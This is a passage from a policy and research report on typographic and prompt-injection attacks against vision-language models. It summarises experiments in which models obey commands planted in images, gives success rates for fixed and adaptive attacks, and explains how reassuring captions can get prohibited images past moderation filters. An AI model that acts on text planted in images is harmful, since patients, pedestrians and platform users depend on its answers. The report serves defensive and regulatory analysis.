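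A common proposal is that a model should treat text in an image as evidence about the scene and never as a command. *Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether models can do this. The researchers gave six models a typed instruction and a conflicting one in an image, such as to write about a cat and to write about a dog. The models followed the typed instruction between 2 and 300 times as often as the one in the image. But when the only instruction was in an image, all six almost always obeyed it. A preference for typed instructions may therefore not protect a self-driving car from a "turn left" sign, because the car's typed instructions might not contradict the sign.

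The researchers used this preference as a defence by turning documents that might contain planted commands into images. In one set of tests, each model had to answer questions about a document without carrying out the command. With fixed attacks, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 mini never carried out the command from an image, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 55.4% of cases and Grok 4.3 in 64.3%. When attackers could adapt their wording, the rate for GPT-5.4 mini rose to 17.8% in the worst case.

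Some 2026 models can therefore treat text in an image as "never a command" under favourable conditions. In the study, the defender controlled how the image looked, whereas someone who makes a road sign chooses its appearance. The study also excludes attacks designed as images. The protection may be temporary, because the preference for typed text weakened when the researchers trained models on harmless instructions in images, and companies have good reasons to train assistants to follow instructions on a screen.

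Even perfect obedience to the rule would leave false labels, such as "no bleeding", untouched. A model also has to give such statements the right weight. In the language of probability:

odds after reading = odds from the picture × (chance of this text if there is bleeding / chance of this text if there is none)

Suppose the picture in a surgical frame gives odds of 99 to 1 that there is bleeding, and a "no bleeding" caption appears in 5% of frames with bleeding and 95% of frames without. The caption divides the odds by 19, which leaves about 5 to 1, so the model should still report bleeding. If the picture gave odds of only 3 to 1, the same caption would reduce them to about 1 to 6, and the model should change its answer, which could be wrong even though the reasoning was correct. If an attacker may have written the caption, the 5% and 95% no longer hold, and the caption should count for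 much less. The model usually can't tell from the image who wrote it.

The SCAM tests showed that many models don't meet even the easier standard in the first case. GPT-4o came close to ignoring unrelated words in those tests, but GPT-4.1-mini, a later and smaller model, scored only 54.8% on the self-generated captions in the QuISE tests. The results of balanced training are the most promising evidence that a model can learn to use text selectively. But each question in that test was about either an object or a piece of text, while a self-driving car needs information from both a road worker's sign and the road to determine whether to stop.

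## What the law requires of developers and operators

The main EU, US and British laws on medical devices, vehicles and online platforms don't mention misleading text in images. Some cover manipulated inputs in general terms, while others require a safe product or a risk assessment without naming any cause of error.

| Rule | Does it cover deliberately misleading inputs? | Who must act | Applies from |
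|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 (robustness) | Yes, by name | Developers of high-risk systems | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 (human oversight) | Not by name | Developers of high-risk systems | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Only as information security | Device makers | May 2021 |
| US device cybersecurity law | Only as cybersecurity | Makers of devices that can go online | March 2023 |
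| UN Regulation 155 (vehicle cybersecurity) | Only as cyber threats | Carmakers | July 2022 in the EU, for new types |
| UN Regulation 157 (automated lane keeping) | Not by name | Carmakers | January 2021 |
| US vehicle safety law | Not by name, but it covers any safety defect | Carmakers | Long in force |
| EU Digital Services Act | Yes, as manipulation of the service | Very large platforms | August 2023 |
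| UK Online Safety Act | Not by name | Platforms | March 2025 |

### Medical software in the United States

Software intended to analyse medical images for diagnosis or treatment is a medical device in US law. In 2016, Congress exempted some software that advises doctors, but not software that analyses images. The FDA's non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026), counts X-rays, pathology slides and skin photos as medical images, as well as ordinary pictures that software analyses for a medical purpose. Software that gives medical recommendations to patients instead of professionals is also a device.

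The new guidance is more lenient about software that doesn't analyse images. According to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026), the 2022 version treated software as a device if it gave a single answer instead of a list of options. The FDA now doesn't intend to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. A program therefore doesn't need FDA authorisation to turn a radiologist's written findings into a summary with a recommended diagnosis for a doctor to finalise. The exemption would not apply if the program analysed the scan. But a false sentence in the written findings could cause errors in the exempt program too.

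For exempt software, the guidance recommends telling the doctor about missing, corrupted or unexpected inputs. A warning that text in a scan may have affected the answer would serve the same purpose, but the recommendation doesn't cover software that analyses scans.

Under a US cybersecurity law, anyone seeking authorisation since March 2023 for a medical device that can connect to the internet has had to submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, have processes that give reasonable assurance of security, and list the device's software components. The law doesn't settle whether a model's tendency to rely on captions is a vulnerability. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI devices addresses the problem more directly, listing inputs altered to make a model give a wrong answer among the threats. But the draft isn't binding, and an outdated pen label isn't an attack. The FDA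 could still ask about such labels when it reviews whether a device is safe and effective.

Whether software counts as a medical device depends on what its maker intends it to do, so a general chatbot may not count even if people show it their scans. The FDA can infer intent from a company's public statements, and Elon Musk's invitation to submit X-rays to Grok might be evidence of it.

### Medical software in the European Union

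The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires makers to manage risks and to develop software according to the state of the art, including in information security. The AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems. Under guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group, MDCG (2025), medical AI is high-risk if it is a device or a safety component of one, and if it needs approval from an independent assessor, known as a notified body. A lawyer quoted by RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, says that in practice this means roughly Class IIa and above, which includes software that analyses scans for disease. Osborne Clarke's *Life Sciences and Healthcare* notes that proposed changes to the classification of medical software could change which systems count as high-risk.

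Phone assistants for blind people may fall below the high-risk threshold. If the maker markets an app as compensating for a disability, the app may be a medical device, but probably one in the lowest class, which usually doesn't require assessment by a notified body. In its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026), the European Commission doesn't exempt consumer products as such, but it expects many of them not to meet the conditions. The high-risk rules could therefore fail to protect some of the people least able to check a model's answer.

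### What Articles 14 and 15 require

Article 15 covers both accidents and attacks. Its fourth paragraph, which the European Commission's *Article 15* reproduces, requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. These seem to include a label left over from a previous patient. The fifth paragraph requires resilience against outsiders who try to alter a system's output. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which describes a typographic attack almost exactly.

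Neither paragraph sets a minimum score. Developers must declare their system's accuracy in the instructions, but Article 15 doesn't specify whether the test images should contain text. A company could test only clean images and declare 98% accuracy for a model whose accuracy falls to 58% when misleading words appear. Article 13 makes this harder because the instructions must also describe known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy. After so many published experiments, a developer would struggle to argue that misleading text was unforeseeable.

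Article 14 requires developers to design systems that people can oversee effectively. Those people must be able to override the system and stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Article 26 requires hospitals and other operators to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires anyone to measure how many errors these people catch, although the experiments on reviewers suggest that training alone doesn't prevent over-reliance.

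The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, gives some help to the many companies that will build products around another company's closed model. If a company turns a general AI system into a high-risk one, the original developer must disclose known limitations and "failure modes" and provide technical access for testing. The developer can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A supplier whose model becomes part of a high-risk product must still agree in writing what information and access to give the product's maker.

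### Which date applies to which product

The same amendment postponed the high-risk duties, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and border control, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which Annex I covers.

The later date applies to medical devices, but two provisions could weaken or delay the requirements for them. The first requires the Commission to specify by August 2027 where medical device law already protects people at least as well as the AI Act. The Commission can then limit the matching duties in the Act, including those in Articles 14 and 15. The second exempts systems already on the market when the requirements take effect. If a company sells the first unit of a report-drafting tool in July 2028, it can keep selling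 that tool without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A company that replaces its model every few months may lose the exemption quickly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

Article 15 does not become binding for cars on either date. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* links the August 2028 date to products in Section A of Annex I, which includes medical devices, but vehicles are in Section B. Only a few articles of the Act apply to Section B products, and Articles 14 and 15 are not among them. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it adopts new vehicle rules. According to the amendment's preamble, the requirements are expected to enter such laws "in due course", with no deadline.

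Aviation law, which covers drones, works similarly. Machinery, which can include mobile robots, also moved to Section B in 2026, but the Commission must add equivalent requirements for it that apply by 2 August 2028.

The new Article 60a could still be useful for cars. It lets EU countries allow real-world tests of AI in Section B products to check whether the AI meets the Act's requirements, including robustness. A country could use it to approve a test of a complete car with a false sign and a dummy pedestrian.

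### The rules for vehicles

Carmakers in the EU need approval before they can sell a new type of car. Under UN Regulation 155, they must identify cyber threats, test their protections and report on attacks at least once a year. The regulation's examples mostly concern servers, wireless messages and software updates. An approval authority could argue that a false road sign is a threat to the camera, which is an electronic component, but a carmaker could reply that no one gained access to the car's systems.

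Industry standards leave a similar gap. ISO/SAE 21434 covers vehicle cybersecurity, while ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the system interprets its surroundings incorrectly. A poster that unintentionally misleads a car clearly falls under ISO 21448, but a sign made to deceive the car could fall under both standards, so the team working on each could assume that the other is testing for it.

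UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping on roads without pedestrians or cyclists, where handwritten notices are rare. The EU has had separate approval rules for fully driverless vehicles since 2022, and countries in the UN's vehicle forum have been drafting a broader regulation for automated driving.

In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles, and no federal standard tests how a driving model responds to written words. The government's main powers apply after sale. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must notify NHTSA within five working days and fix the cars free of charge, and NHTSA can order a recall if the company refuses. These powers don't depend on what caused the defect. Waymo's recall over closed freeway ramps and lanes went ahead even though the company left the cause blank on the form. The weakness is that a defect may not come to light until it has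 put someone in danger.

### Why moderation is not generally "high-risk"

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system can be high-risk only if it is part of a regulated product that needs an outside assessment or has a use listed in Annex III. A moderation model is not normally part of such a product, and Annex III does not list content moderation.

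The closest listed use may be AI intended to influence elections. According to the European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked*, the draft guidelines exclude general recommender systems from this category even if they affect political opinions, because that isn't their intended purpose. The same reasoning should exclude a model that removes posts for breaking a platform's rules. The list also includes some police tools, but a platform that reports a suspicious photo is not usually acting on behalf of the police.

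"High-risk" is a legal category, so a system outside it can still cause serious harm. Lawmakers left most regulation of content moderation to the Digital Services Act. The European Parliament and Council call that law's risk assessments and audits the "first point of entry" for assessing AI built into very large platforms.

Under the Digital Services Act, a platform that removes a post must give its reasons. Except on small platforms, the user can then appeal, and software alone may not decide the appeal. The family whose card game picture was blocked for the caption "gin rummy night" could therefore have a person review the decision. Someone who reported the picture of beer captioned "apple juice" could also appeal if the platform refused to act, but no one can appeal if the picture is never reported.

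Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess serious risks every year, including how their moderation systems and deliberate manipulation of the service affect those risks. Misleading captions fit the description of deliberate manipulation, but the law doesn't prescribe a test for them. Platforms must publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is, but they don't have to give separate figures for images that contain text.

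The UK Online Safety Act requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content, remove such content swiftly once they know about it, and handle complaints about wrongful removals. They must reassess the risk before any significant change to the service. Replacing human reviewers with a model would probably count as such a change, but the Act doesn't require platforms to test the model on images with misleading text.

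Developers of image generators face a stricter rule from 2 December 2026, when the EU bans some systems that can produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. If such output is foreseeable and reproducible, the developer needs adequate safeguards, which may include a moderation model. The safeguards must account for foreseeable ways to bypass them that need no significant technical change. Adding a few reassuring words to a picture takes very little skill, so a filter that misses prohibited images when such words are added may not be adequate.

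### One label under three regimes

Suppose the words "training dummy" appear in three images. A technician leaves them on a patient's scan after a teaching session, and the model classifies a real injury as simulated. A pedestrian wears a jacket with the words on it, and a robotaxi's model labels the person a mannequin. Someone captions a photo of a real hostage with the words, and a moderation model approves it as a staged scene. In each case, someone suffers an injury that a correct answer could have prevented. The table shows the legal position in the EU.

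| | Scan | Robotaxi | Posted photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must test beforehand? | The device maker, for general safety now and usually under Article 15 from August 2028 | The carmaker, for general safety and cybersecurity | Nobody has to test the model for this; a very large platform must assess its moderation risks |
| Who must report afterwards? | The device maker, usually within 15 days of learning of a serious incident, or 10 if someone died | The carmaker, to the approval authority | Nobody has to report the model's error; the platform must tell the police if it comes to suspect a threat to life |
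| Who may have to compensate the victim? | The maker if the device was defective; the hospital if it was negligent | The vehicle's insurer, and the maker if the car was defective | The hostage-taker; the platform only if it broke its own legal duties |

None of the three has an explicit duty to test for misleading text, such as the words "training dummy". The device maker comes closest to having one, because Article 15 will cover the leftover label as a possible inconsistency in the environment and a planted label as an attack. The pedestrian probably has the clearest route to compensation, since cars must have liability insurance. The patient may never learn that a label misled the model.

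A new EU directive on defective products should make such claims easier. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. Victims don't have to prove that the maker was careless. A court can order a company to disclose evidence. It can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove. This could help a patient whose hospital has kept the scan but can't examine the model. The directive covers injury but not the loss of an account, so someone wrongly banned would have to use the Digital Services Act, a contract or other national law.

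In the United States, the device maker would normally have 30 days to report the injury to the FDA, and the robotaxi company would have five days to report a collision with a pedestrian. Claims against either would mostly depend on state law. The hostage's family would have a much harder case against the platform, because Section 230, a federal law, generally protects platforms from liability for what users post.

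### Should the law require a specific test?

A general duty can cover a new kind of attack without a new law. Text is only one of many things that can mislead a model, and a law that named each of them would soon be out of date. If the law set a fixed test, developers could train their models to pass it. A model might learn to reject whatever was written in the image, as may have happened in the retraining experiments by Waseda and colleagues, and then do badly on pathology slides.

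But a broad duty lets developers choose their evidence of compliance. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* suggests yes-or-no checks, such as whether the company has run and recorded robustness tests under difficult or imperfect conditions. A company could answer yes after testing blurred scans, without testing any scans with added text. This matters because, in the SCAM results, models that performed almost equally well with blank notes differed widely once the notes had words on them. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, by Nolte and colleagues, also finds shortcomings in the Act's robustness provisions and offers its analysis as a guide for standards and measurement methods.

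The case for requiring a specific test is stronger, provided that the test is set out in a technical standard, which is easier to revise than a law. Article 15 already requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. A standard could require developers to test a model on the same images with no text, true text and false text, using words typical of the setting, and to publish all three results. This would show whether the model follows text even when it is false, or ignores it even when it is true.

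The cost would be modest for a company that already has suitable images. By the rule of three, a developer would need about 300 independent images without a failure to show with 95% confidence that false text spoils fewer than 1% of a model's correct answers. Covering different languages, scanners or types of sign would require more images. A regulator could begin by requiring only publication and later set pass marks for each use, since an error rate that is tolerable in spam sorting could be unacceptable in a car.
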